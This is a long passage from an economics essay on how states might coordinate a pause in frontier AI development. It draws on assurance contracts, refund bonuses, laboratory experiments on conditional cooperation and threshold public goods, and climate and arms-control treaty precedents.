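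If the safety from a pause builds up gradually as more states join, a treaty has to create its own threshold by releasing everyone when too few sign. States then know how many signatures the treaty needs, but not how many pauses safety requires, and seven states might pause only to learn that they needed an eighth. Nitzan and Romano (1990) studied this kind of uncertainty in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* and found that when people contribute before they know what a good will cost, often no equilibrium provides enough of it.

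### When all ten must sign

If the contract instead binds nobody unless all ten states sign, and nothing else changes, a government gets 6 when it and all nine others sign, and 0 otherwise. Signing is never worse than refusing and sometimes better, which economists call weakly dominant. As with the all-ten pledge in the original example, a government can no longer free-ride by refusing. The mayor's last announcement and the San Francisco marchers' demand work the same way.

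However, any one state can now block the pause, and a state that knows its signature is the last one needed may ask for something in return. Ten pauses are also wasteful, because three governments each give up 4 units for a pause that adds nothing. The states end up with 60 units in total, when seven pauses would leave them with 72.

Although signing is weakly dominant, a government that is sure another will refuse has no reason either to sign or not to sign. Any combination of eight or fewer signatures is therefore stable, and all but one of the 1,014 equilibria in the example end in failure. For a town of 25, Tabarrok puts the number of equilibria at more than 33 million. If signing carries a small burden, the only equilibria left are that everyone signs or no one does. But the burden also makes doubt more dangerous, because anyone who doubts that the others will sign then prefers not to.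 In the story, the burden is the walk to the town hall. For a government, it might be a quarrel with its own AI companies over a treaty that never comes into force.

### Paying people for signing a contract that fails

Tabarrok's remedy is the dominant assurance contract, which an entrepreneur offers to *N* people. If at least *K* people accept, each of them pays the entrepreneur *S*, and the entrepreneur produces the good. If fewer accept, the entrepreneur pays each person who accepted a refund bonus, *F*. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which the good is worth $100 to each person and costs each signer $80. Someone whose signature completes the contract gains $20, and someone who signs a contract that fails collects the bonus.

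In the ten-state example with a threshold of ten, a bonus of 1 is plenty.

| Other states that sign | Sign, no bonus | Sign, bonus of 1 | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Signing is now strictly better than not signing, whatever the others do. Even a government that expects the treaty to fail has a reason to sign, so expecting failure no longer causes it. All ten sign, and nobody collects the bonus. Tabarrok compares this to a promise to repay bank depositors in full, which prevents the run that would have made the promise expensive. In his model, the bonus only has to exceed the cost of signing, by however small an amount.

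If the contract fails anyway, the entrepreneur pays every signer the bonus, which comes to 9 with nine signers and a bonus of 1. An entrepreneur accepts that risk because a successful contract brings in ten payments of *S*. Nobody collects a fee when states pause, so the guarantor would have to be a government or a foundation that wanted the pause for its own sake.

The bonus does much less when the threshold is seven. It still eliminates the equilibria in which the contract fails, because any government outside a failing contract would want to join and be paid. But once seven governments have signed, the contract will succeed, so a bonus paid only on failure is worth nothing to the eighth, however large it is. If governments sign at random as before, a bonus of 1 raises the chance of success only from 59 percent to about 65 percent. To win over the free-rider, the contract would have to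 give signers a benefit that outsiders can't share. Tabarrok shows that accepting is dominant at any threshold if only those who accept can use the good, as with a toll bridge. A pause, however, would also make governments outside the contract safer. Its sponsors could add a benefit reserved for signers, but in the example it would have to be worth more than 4 to each of them.

The bonus also doesn't guarantee success when people don't know how much others value the good. In one of Tabarrok's examples, each person's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the good costs nothing to produce. An entrepreneur seeking the most profit then requires about half the group to sign, and the contract fails half the time.

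### Experiments with refunds

R. Mark Isaac, Schmidtz and James Walker tested refunds in 1989 with thresholds of 108, 216 and 248 tokens. Cadsby and Maynes (1999) report in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* that the threshold level seemed to make no difference in the later rounds without a refund, but that with a refund, groups did dramatically better at the two higher thresholds. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of a higher threshold from that of a higher reward, because the two rose together.

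Cadsby and Maynes varied them independently. They ran 45 sessions, each with ten students who received 10 tokens a round and decided privately how many to give. If the group reached a threshold of 25, 50 or 75 tokens, everyone received a reward. Most groups played 25 rounds. At the 50-token threshold with a reward of 7.5, two groups without a refund never succeeded and were giving almost nothing by the last five rounds. A group with a refund was giving an average of 49 tokens a round at the end. It succeeded in seven of the 25 rounds and fell just short in the others.

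Across all the sessions, the refund mattered most when the threshold was high. Over the last five rounds, it was associated with about 24 extra tokens per round at the 50-token threshold and 60 at the 75-token threshold, but it had no significant effect at the 25-token threshold. That makes sense if people hold back because they fear wasting their tokens, since a high threshold puts more tokens at risk. Higher rewards also brought more success, with or without a refund.

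In the sessions most like a pause, students had to give all 10 tokens or none. The reward required at least five givers out of ten and was two or three times what each giver put in, compared with two and a half times in the ten-state example.

| Reward | Rounds won without a refund | Rounds won with a refund |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 3 of 14 and 2 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| 30 tokens | 1 of 25 and 2 of 25 | 10 of 25 |

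The refund helped a great deal, but the groups that had it still failed most of the time. The calculation that gave 59 percent for the seven-state contract predicts success rates of 34 percent for the smaller reward here and 62 percent for the larger. The actual rates were 32 and 40 percent. This is only a rough check, with one group in each refund cell, but it gives no reason to think people manage these contracts better than the theory predicts. Students who could give any amount did better than those who had to give all or nothing, probably because an equal share is an obvious target. A treaty that only lets governments pause or not pause would lose that advantage.

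### Experiments with bonuses

Robertas Zubrickas adapted the bonus to contributions of any size. In Zubrickas (2014), *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, each contributor to a failed campaign gets a refund plus a bonus proportional to the contribution, and competition for these bonuses brings the total up to the target. The first laboratory test, Cason and Zubrickas (2017), *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, found that people broadly responded to the bonus as the theory predicts, but with systematic deviations.

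*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) reports a later experiment in which groups of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars. Each student knew privately what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 experimental dollars, so an average project was worth twice its cost. Pledges appeared immediately on everyone's screen, and students could not withdraw them. Some projects offered no bonus. Others offered a bonus of 20 percent of a student's pledge, either for pledges made at any time or only for those made in the first minute.

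| Bonus | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects | Average bonus bill per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | – |
| 20%, any time | 60.5% | 29 | 21 |
| 20%, first minute only | 67.0% | 50 | 13 |

Both bonuses led to higher success rates than no bonus, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. With a smaller early bonus of 10 percent, the success rate was only 49 percent.

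Projects without a bonus tended to fail early. Students who saw little money come in during the first minute were less likely to give in the second, and more than a fifth of the students in failed campaigns gave nothing. When pledges made at any time could earn a bonus, nearly every campaign raised enough that one student could profitably have covered the rest alone. But students waited for one another, so campaigns typically reached that point with ten seconds left, and some failed in the final rush. When only early pledges could earn a bonus, campaigns reached that point about halfway through. A treaty with a closing date would likewise encourage governments to wait for one another, and a sponsor could respond by rewarding only those that sign early.

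In theory the sponsor never pays, but a third of the laboratory campaigns failed even under the best scheme. Cason and colleagues calculate that a fundraiser who set the target 10 percent above cost would still have come out slightly ahead by offering the early bonus, because more projects succeeded. The sponsor of a pause would have no such margin, but if the laboratory results carry over, it could expect to pay only about 4 percent of the target.

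The newest experiment comes closest to the seven-state contract. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports on this work, by the same three economists. Several owners must agree to sell before a project can go ahead, and holdouts can earn more than sellers. The experiment tested a bonus for owners who had agreed to a sale that fell through. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35 percent, and groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often. A bonus therefore seems able to help a good deal even where it doesn't remove the temptation to free-ride.

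Offering a bonus may also signal that a project is strong. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, argue that organizers with strong projects are more willing to offer a bonus because they are less likely to have to pay it. By the same logic, a government that offered to pay the signers of a pause treaty if the treaty failed would signal that it expected the treaty to succeed.

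### What states lack

*Making Markets Work Better* supports using refund bonuses for bridges, harbours and canals, but concedes that fleets and armies may need different institutions. An AI pause is more like fleets and armies.

The most serious gap is the lack of a court. Tabarrok remarks in a note that he is modelling a contract, and so assumes that someone can enforce it. Without enforcement, the unanimous contract still gives every government a reason to sign, but three of them can gain by cheating. All ten states have signed and paused, but safety requires only seven, so a government that quietly resumes training gets 10 instead of 6, and so do the next two. Once only seven are left, each has a reason of its own to stay.

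The seven-state contract, by contrast, does little to stop a government from staying out, but if exactly seven sign and all of them know that safety depends on every one, none gains by cheating. States that can't enforce compliance might prefer a threshold set at the minimum needed for safety, even though it lets some governments free-ride. This works only if safety collapses when one of the seven leaves. If each pause contributes its own unit, as in the original example, every signer gains 3 by cheating, whatever the threshold.

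Without a court, the release clause is doubtful too. The threat that nobody will pause if too few states sign works only if the signatories would carry it out. Suppose nine states sign a contract that needs ten. They are free to go on racing, which gives each of them 0, but any seven of them could then sign a new contract and get 6 each. If the tenth government expects this and plans to free-ride on the second contract, it has a good reason to refuse the first, so signing is no longer dominant.

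States also have no escrow, where a third party holds what people have pledged until the count. In the experiments, software took the tokens, blocked withdrawals and paid every refund. Governments can't deposit a pause, because it is a long series of decisions not to train something. They could post money as a bond instead, but that would penalize them for breaking the promise and wouldn't carry it out in advance. A guarantor could likewise decline to pay the bonus. The bonus would also need a firm closing date, because a treaty that stays open for signature indefinitely never officially fails, so the bonus would never fall due.

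A refund is easy to arrange only if signatories do nothing before the signatures are counted. A government that has only signed can keep training AI until then and lose nothing. But if it starts winding down its programmes in good faith and the treaty fails, it can't recover the lost months, and part of the −4 loss returns.

The experiments also treat contributions as interchangeable. Students in the crowdfunding games valued the projects differently, but anyone's dollar could make up a shortfall. If the United States or China keeps training, no number of other governments can make up for it, so a threshold of seven states is wrong if it can be met without both of them. If only their two pauses matter, the contract is a unanimous one between two parties, and each can block the pause but cannot free-ride on the other's.

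That would also settle who should be eligible for a bonus. A commenter on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people who don't care about a project might pledge only to collect the bonus, and be upset when they "lose" their money. A country with no frontier AI companies could sign every pause treaty on offer, collect the bonus whenever one failed and give up nothing when one succeeded.

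A streetlight stays up once the neighbours have paid for it, but states have to keep pausing for years, and the gains and losses that persuaded them to sign can change. A government that expected to lose 4 by pausing when it signed might find five years later, with a new rival or a weaker economy, that it was losing 12. It would then do better to leave even if its departure ended the pause, since a safe world is worth only 10 to it. In laboratory experiments, Cadsby and Maynes were surprised by how often groups reached a successful equilibrium and then abandoned it, apparently because some members were trying to get others to contribute more. In the crowdfunding experiment, success became less common in later rounds. Those students played for only about an hour, under rules they could not break.

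## Pledges that match what others do

An assurance contract is all or nothing, but a state can also pledge to slow its AI development roughly as much as others slow theirs. In laboratory experiments, many people roughly match what others do, even when they haven't signed an agreement.

### How closely people match

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured whether people give more when others do. They put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so a student lost 0.6 tokens by contributing one, and a purely selfish student would give nothing.

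Each student chose an ordinary contribution and filled in a table of how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die roll then selected one member of each group to contribute according to their table, and the other three gave their ordinary contributions. The students played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation for generosity.

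Half the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. About 30 percent entered zero in every row. Another 14 percent roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less. Even the conditional cooperators tended to give a little less than the others did. Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and only about 12 percent of the 22 students' entries were higher than the others' contributions.

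Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this explains why contributions decline in almost all repeated public goods experiments. Suppose a group has one free rider and three members who each give 90 percent of what the other three gave on average in the previous round. If the three start at 10 tokens, they give 6 in the second round and less than 1 by the sixth. Without the free rider, they would still give about 6 in the sixth round. The free rider therefore causes most of the decline, though contributions would eventually fall anyway because each member gives slightly less than the others did.

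Later experiments also find that some people match what others give, but the share varies. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, adapted the same method to a wider range of incentives and classed a quarter of participants as "strong" conditional cooperators. People also don't always match the contributions they expect from others. In *Partial coercion, conditional cooperation, and self-commitment in voluntary contributions to public goods*, people correctly expected more from group members who were forced to contribute, but did not give correspondingly more themselves. A law that slowed American labs might likewise convince Chinese labs that the Americans had slowed without persuading them to do the same.

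### Making the offers binding

In the Zurich experiment, only one table per group took effect, and the other three contributions were fixed. If all four tables took effect, each student's contribution would depend on everyone else's, so the group would need a rule for calculating the four contributions together.

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) proposes a simple mechanism for yes-or-no contributions. Everyone states how many contributors they require, and the largest group whose members' conditions are all met has to contribute. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) describes how this worked in groups of five over 20 rounds. Each member had 10 points a round to keep or invest, and each investment gave 6 points to every member who benefited from the project. If three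 members each required two others, the fourth required all four others and the fifth refused, the first three had to invest.

| Share investing in the last ten rounds | Ordinary voluntary giving | Conditional offers |
|---|---|---|
| Members knew that everyone benefited | 60% | 93% |
| Members knew only whether they themselves benefited | 53% | 81% |

The second row counts only people who benefited. The two methods began at similar levels, but only voluntary giving declined. When members knew that everyone benefited, four or five of them invested in every group in each of the last four rounds. When they didn't know, investment collapsed in many groups at the very end. Some members tried to free-ride, and because the others' offers were conditional, two or more defections usually brought investment down to zero. Conditional offers discourage members from defecting alone for the same reason,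 but they can turn a few defections into a complete breakdown.

Repetition matters because a single round has many equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes. Over many rounds, people can safely try more ambitious offers. Suppose six states in the ten-state example are pausing. The four that are still racing get 6 each, the same as they would get from a full pause, so each can safely offer to pause if all nine others do. If seven are pausing, the other three get 7 each and would lose by making that offer. Reischmann and Oechssler's theory therefore predicts that between seven and ten states end up pausing, so conditional offers can rescue a weak agreement but may still leave up to three free riders.

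Contributions can also vary in size. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019) let people offer to give a certain amount if the total reached another amount. When participants knew one another's preferences, almost 80 percent of outcomes were efficient, meaning that no alternative would have made someone better off without making anyone worse off. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) has each player submit two offers, one that preserves the current agreement and one that proposes something better. A government could then propose deeper cuts without endangering those already agreed. Oechssler also describes a fundraiser for Ukraine in which each person chose a number and promised to donate that many euros if at least that many people promised at least as much. It raised more than €60,000.

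### Three states and their schedules

In *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, Heitzig (2025) extends the idea to complete schedules. Each state submits a function giving the most it will do for every combination of actions by the others. The only restriction is that a state cannot offer less when the others do more. An algorithm then finds the largest set of actions consistent with every schedule.

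Suppose states A, B and C each offer to cut the computing power they use to train frontier models, in steps of 10 percent. Each state's offer depends on the smaller of the other two states' cuts.

| Smaller of the other two cuts | A will cut | B will cut | C will cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

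One way to find the answer is to start with the largest cut for every state, then repeatedly lower each state's cut to what its schedule allows, given the others' cuts in the previous step.

| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | 20% |

Another step changes nothing, so A and C cut by 20 percent and B by 30. All three schedules would also be satisfied if A and C cut by 10 percent and B by 20, or if no state cut at all, but the algorithm finds the largest set of cuts that satisfies them. There is always a single largest set. If two sets of cuts satisfy the schedules, so does the set that gives each state the larger of its two cuts, because no state offers less when the others do more.

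A treaty that required 30 percent cuts from everyone would have failed, because C will cut only 20 percent even if the others cut 30. One that required 20 percent would have succeeded, but B would have cut less than it was willing to. Schedules are useful when governments differ like this and nobody knows in advance where to set a common threshold.

They are also sensitive to shading. Suppose C always offers 10 percentage points less than the smaller of the other two cuts. A only matches, so it comes down to C's level. C then drops 10 points below A, and the algorithm repeats these steps until all three cuts are zero. This is the decline that Fischbacher and colleagues described, except that it happens within a single calculation. To prevent it, someone has to do more than match. If A offered 10 points more than the smaller of the other two cuts, the three would settle at 30, 30 and 20 percent.

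Heitzig proves that any outcome that leaves every state at least as well off as no agreement can be a Nash equilibrium. A modest agreement can therefore persist even if every state would prefer a better one. If groups of states can revise their schedules together, the stable outcomes are those in which no group could make all its members better off by cooperating among themselves while everyone else fell back to business as usual. These outcomes are all efficient, but they may not maximize total welfare, and in some problems none exists.

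Governments could reach one of these outcomes by taking turns to set their schedules. Each picks its favourite outcome from those the others' schedules allow, then offers as much as it can without ending up worse off than in that outcome. If they all start with empty schedules, one round is enough. Heitzig concedes this is not entirely realistic, because a government that moves early may later realize it could have got more by offering less. In simulations of three countries that offered less than they could and revised their climate laws one at a time, nearly all runs came close to a stable outcome within 30 years, which may be acceptable for climate policy but is far too slow for AI.

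The scheme assumes that the schedules are binding. Heitzig and Oechssler both suggest setting them in national laws, so that each government's obligations would adjust automatically to what the others' laws required. A government that only announced its schedule would show what it was willing to do, but could ignore the result.

### One number for everyone

A simpler approach is to negotiate a single commitment that applies equally to all countries. MacKay, Cramton and colleagues made this case in *Nature* in "Price carbon – I will if you will", and summarize it in *How to design climate negotiations* (2015). They argue that individual commitments followed by reviews won't solve the problem but a common commitment can, and they recommend a global carbon price. *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation*, by Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, adds that a uniform price gives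 negotiators an obvious point to agree on and leaves each country free to reach it through a tax, tradable permits or both.

The reasoning behind the all-ten pledge also works for small steps. Suppose the states in the ten-state example can pause partially, with losses and gains proportional to how much they pause. If all ten increase their restraint by a tenth of a full pause, each loses 0.4 and gains 1, so even a state that would never take the step alone has good reason to vote for it as a common rule.

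Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested this with groups of four people who differed in wealth and in how much they gained from a common project. Anyone could stay out of the negotiations. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, with each participant deciding only their own investment. Others negotiated a tailored list that set a separate amount for each participant and took effect only if all accepted it. The remaining groups negotiated one minimum for everyone, set at the lowest proposal, so nobody had to invest more than they had proposed. In some sessions, people could break these agreements freely.

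| What the group negotiated | Investment if agreements were binding | Investment if they were not |
|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 45% | 34% |
| A tailored list | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for everyone | 83% | 52% |

The percentages are shares of the investment that would have been best for the group as a whole. Tailored lists did badly mainly because participants agreed on one only 43 percent of the time. When they did agree, they committed to 87 percent of the best level on average. In a further test with binding agreements, all four people had the same wealth and gains, so an equal split was obvious. Tailored lists then did about as well as a common minimum (58 and 57 percent). The advantage of a common minimum seems to come from helping parties that differ to agree, which would matter a great deal for states as different as the United States, China and France.

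Without enforcement, groups with a common minimum promised 78 percent of the best level and invested 52 percent, although selfish people would have invested nothing. The promises evidently influenced some people, even though breaking them carried no penalty. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest that many people dislike breaking their word completely, even when they would earn more by doing so. This is weak support for relying on an unenforced pause, since a government under pressure from its rivals may feel less bound than a student in Munich. Enforcement added 31 percentage points to investment under a common minimum but only 11 to 14 under the other two methods, so good rules and enforcement work best together.

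Under the lowest-proposal rule, one participant who proposes zero brings everyone down to zero, and among 192 countries some will always want to do nothing. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore favour starting with a club of major economies such as the United States, Europe, China and Japan. An AI club would still need both the United States and China, so either could bring everyone's commitment down to zero.

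### The EU's offer before Copenhagen

The European Union made an offer of this kind in March 2007. Its leaders committed the EU to cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 ended with countries listing targets they had each chosen. The EU did not consider its condition met and stayed at 20 percent.

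Nobody had agreed on what would count as "comparable". It could have meant equal percentages, equal costs or equal emissions per person. Even equal percentages depend on the starting year. The United States offered to cut emissions by about 17 percent from 2005 levels by 2020, which looked close to the EU's 20 percent from 1990 levels. Measured from 1990, the American cut was only about 4 percent. "Adequately" was even vaguer, and the EU was the judge of both terms. Other governments couldn't tell how much they had to do to get the extra 10 points, and the EU could always decide that they hadn't done enough. The offer also had only one step, so a partial improvement by others would not have increased the EU's cut.

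Clearer wording might not have been enough. In *Climate leadership by conditional commitments*, Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018) ran an experiment in which one leader could promise to contribute more if three followers did. They found that such a promise may help if it is credible and if keeping it makes a difference to the followers' welfare. The EU's offer did poorly on both counts. The extra cut, 10 percent of the EU's 1990 emissions, was only about 1 percent of the world's annual total, a small reward for an expensive change of policy by the United States or China. The threat to withhold it was also fairly weak, since EU emissions were about 31 percent below 1990 levels by 2020 anyway, partly because of the pandemic. A conditional offer gives others a reason to act only if they expect that the promised effort will not happen otherwise.

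By that standard, the United States or China would have far more to offer in AI than the EU had in climate policy. A government has a great deal to gain from a promise to slow down if the promise comes from the rival it fears most.

Conditional pledges have remained common in climate policy. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, some countries promised larger cuts if they received foreign money or if others did more. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, doubt that such conditions do much to bring about more ambitious international deals, and think they are better suited to building support at home. In experiments in ten major emitting countries, Aklin and colleagues found that only unconditional pledges by foreign governments increased public support for ambitious policy. Governments don't always follow public opinion, but the finding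 counts against the hope that a conditional AI pledge would lead citizens of rival states to press their governments. An unconditional first step, followed by larger conditional ones, might work better. The EU's offer had that structure, though its conditional step was too vague and too small.

### What an AI pledge could scale

Graded pledges need a quantity that governments can raise or lower, and AI has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. The main candidates are a cap on computing power, a speed limit and the length of a pause.

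A cap on the computing power used to train any one model would be a single number, like a carbon price, but it would constrain only the states that would otherwise exceed it. A cap just above what the leader used to train its latest model would block the leader's next large increase while leaving a laggard free to catch up. Percentage cuts from each state's current level would share the burden more evenly, but they would reward states that had expanded quickly before the baseline date, and governments would probably argue about that date as they did over 1990 and 2005 in climate negotiations. Any fixed cap also loosens as developers learn to get more from the same computing power.

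A speed limit would cap how much more capable frontier models could become each year. It is the closest option to what Amodei and other company leaders have proposed, and states could tighten it gradually as others did. But it requires an agreed measure of capability, and the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity suggests that even two American companies would struggle to settle on one.

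Length is the easiest part of a pause to compare, since a month is the same everywhere. If three states proposed pauses of twelve, six and three months under the lowest-proposal rule, all three would pause for three months, and the most willing state would lose nothing by proposing twelve. They could then extend the pause a month at a time for as long as everyone kept to it. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) explain in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* that small steps are appealing because they may protect people from contributing much more than the rest of the group. If states could detect cheating within a month, a cheat would gain about a month's head start before the others resumed. But every state has to stop completely on the first day, which a reluctant government might refuse to do.

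Whether partial restraint is worthwhile depends on how safety improves as restraint increases. If every extra month of safety research reduces the risk somewhat, a three-month pause is better than none. If researchers need a year to achieve anything useful, a three-month pause would have the disadvantages of pausing and almost no benefit, and an all-or-nothing contract for a full year would be better.

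States don't all have to offer the same thing. Heitzig describes the package deal at the 1978 Bonn summit as a set of conditional offers in different policy areas. The United States, for example, would reduce oil imports if France cut tariffs, and France would cut tariffs if Germany increased its growth. The conditions were circular, but the algorithm can still find the largest set of promises that satisfies them. In an AI agreement, the United States might offer a lower computing cap in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, and China might offer more inspections as the cap fell. Each government would only have to list the combinations it would accept, so the two wouldn't need to agree on how many inspections are "comparable" to a given cap.

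## Choosing the activation condition

States have to agree on whose promises must be in place before any of them binds, whether they promise to stop outright or to match one another's cuts. They can require a minimum number of states, a minimum share of some total such as emissions or computing power, a list of named states, or a combination. They also have to decide whether the offer expires and what a state owes if it joins late. These choices determine which governments can stop a pause from starting and which can benefit from it without taking part.

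### Counts, shares and names

Three well-known treaties show the main options.

| Treaty | Condition | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 11 ratifications, covering two thirds of 1986 consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 55 parties, covering 55% of emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Never |

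If a treaty's activation condition is only a low number of ratifications, the treaty can take effect without the states that matter most. Requiring the ratifying states to also account for a large enough share of the regulated activity prevents this. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications, which could all have come from small countries, so it also required that the ratifying states represent two thirds of consumption. The Kyoto Protocol and later the Paris Agreement also combined the two tests. China produced about 20 percent of the emissions counted under Paris and the United States about 18 percent, so neither alone could have prevented the agreement from taking effect.

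To be certain that the key states would be bound, the negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty required 44 named states to ratify it before it could take effect. These states had all taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. After Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of the United States and China. The treaty is therefore not in force, even though more than 170 states have ratified it.

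The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of using shares, because Paris let each government choose its own target, so joining required little, whereas the test ban would permanently restrict the nuclear powers. A short list of required states can also work. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) mentions a convention on the north-east Atlantic that could take effect only once all 13 of its parties had joined. It took effect in 1998, six years after it opened for signature. But every state on a list can block the agreement, and many of the 44 on the test ban's list had reactors but no prospect of ever testing a bomb.

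### What a threshold adds

In the standard economic model of environmental treaties, large coalitions fall apart because members have too much to gain by leaving. In *Modesty pays*, Finus (2004) notes that this model cannot explain treaties with as many members as the Montreal Protocol, and lists minimum participation clauses among the changes to the model that might explain them. Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that self-enforcing agreements tend to attract few members when cooperation would achieve the most.

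The ten-state example gives the same result. Suppose that states that sign a treaty keep their word, and pause only if this leaves them better off than racing. With five signers, each gets 5 − 4 = 1, and each outsider gets 5. If one signer left, the other four would gain nothing by pausing, so they would race and the state that left would get 0. All five therefore stay. A sixth state would get 2 by joining but gets 5 outside, so it stays out. Half the states pause, and the ten together get 30 units instead of the 60 that a full pause would give them.

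A pledge can include a clause under which no state pauses unless a set number sign. A threshold of ten prevents free riding, as the all-ten pledge does, but lower thresholds allow it.

| Threshold | Each signer gets | Each outsider gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, or no clause | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 6.0 |

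A government that doesn't know whether it will join the agreement should judge each threshold by its average payoff, and so vote for a threshold of ten. McEvoy and colleagues prove more generally that people who care only about their own earnings, and think everyone is equally likely to join, vote for the threshold that is best for the group.

Governments usually have some idea whether they will end up inside or outside the coalition. One that is sure to be outside prefers a threshold of nine, which gives it 9, to a threshold of ten, which gives it 6, but it also prefers nine to having no clause. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, use this kind of reasoning to explain why all countries often agree on a participation rule even though some do not intend to sign. In their model, states first choose a minimum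 and then decide whether to join, and the clause holds together a partial coalition. A country's vote for a demanding threshold is therefore weak evidence that it plans to join.

Drafters also won't know the payoffs as exactly as the example assumes. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) found that the best ratification level changes little with circumstances. They also found that having many countries involved may improve a treaty's prospects. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag later extended the theory to countries that differ from one another, which is more relevant to AI.

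### When groups choose their own threshold

McEvoy and colleagues tested the theory with 72 people in groups of six, who played 20 rounds together. In each round, the group first voted on how many members an agreement needed. Each person then chose publicly and irrevocably whether to join. If enough joined, each member gave up 10 units, and everyone in the group earned about 4.5 units for each contribution. If too few joined, nobody contributed and everyone kept their 10 units.

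In half the groups every contribution counted, so full participation was best. In the other half, contributions after the third added nothing, so the best outcome was for three people to join and three to free-ride.

| | All six should join | Three should join |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the best threshold | 61% | 43% |
| Rounds in which the group adopted it | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Agreements formed when it did | 82 of 86 | 28 of 59 |
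| Earnings, as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

The clause worked very well when it allowed no free riders. Earlier experiments with similar incentives but no such clause reached 22 to 60.5 percent of the maximum.

In the other groups, when payoffs were equal, someone whose signature would complete a three-person agreement could get 13.5 by joining or 10 by refusing, while each free rider would get 23.5 if the agreement formed. People refused in about half of these rounds, which lowered their own payoff by 3.5 and each free rider's by 13.5. Eighteen of the people who blocked an agreement had voted for a threshold of three. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that they disliked earning less than free riders and had voted for three in the hope of free-riding themselves. Since the groups stayed together, some may also have refused in one round to make others sign first in the next. There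 were only three groups for each version of the payoffs, so the exact rates matter less than the contrast.

The US Senate might well behave like those participants if the president asked it to ratify a pause that left China free to train, even if the pause would leave the United States better off. This is a political argument for a high threshold, in addition to the economic one. McEvoy (2008) found another advantage of a high threshold in an experiment where members could break their commitments and had to pay for enforcement. Contributions to the common good fell under these conditions, but requiring everyone to join raised them significantly.

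### Whether the threshold would hold

A unanimous contract gives the last state little reason to sign if the others would pause without it, as they might when seven pauses are enough for safety. The same problem arises when each pause adds one unit of benefit for every state. If the tenth state refuses, the nine signers get 5 each by pausing anyway and 0 by respecting the unanimity clause. The tenth state can therefore expect 9 by refusing and only 6 by signing.

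Any of the remaining nine could then try the same thing, because eight states would still get 4 each by pausing. The same reasoning applies with eight, seven and six states left, but not with five, because four states would gain nothing by pausing. If everyone expects the signers to lower the threshold whenever that suits them, a threshold of ten produces the same five-state pause as no threshold.

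Delay is one of at least three things that could remove the tenth state's incentive to refuse. If agreeing on a lower threshold takes up part of the period in which a pause would be useful, the tenth state gets only part of the 9. Refusing stops being worthwhile once the delay destroys more than a third of the pause's value. If the pause would have been useful for three years, the delay would have to exceed one year. Diplomats can certainly take that long, but in an emergency the nine could probably agree on new terms in a few weeks.

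Another option is to penalize outsiders. If the nine go ahead and impose a penalty of more than 3 on the tenth, for example through trade restrictions, the tenth gets less than 6 by staying out and would do better to sign. This works even if everyone knows that the nine will drop the clause. But the nine must carry out the penalty, which may hurt them too.

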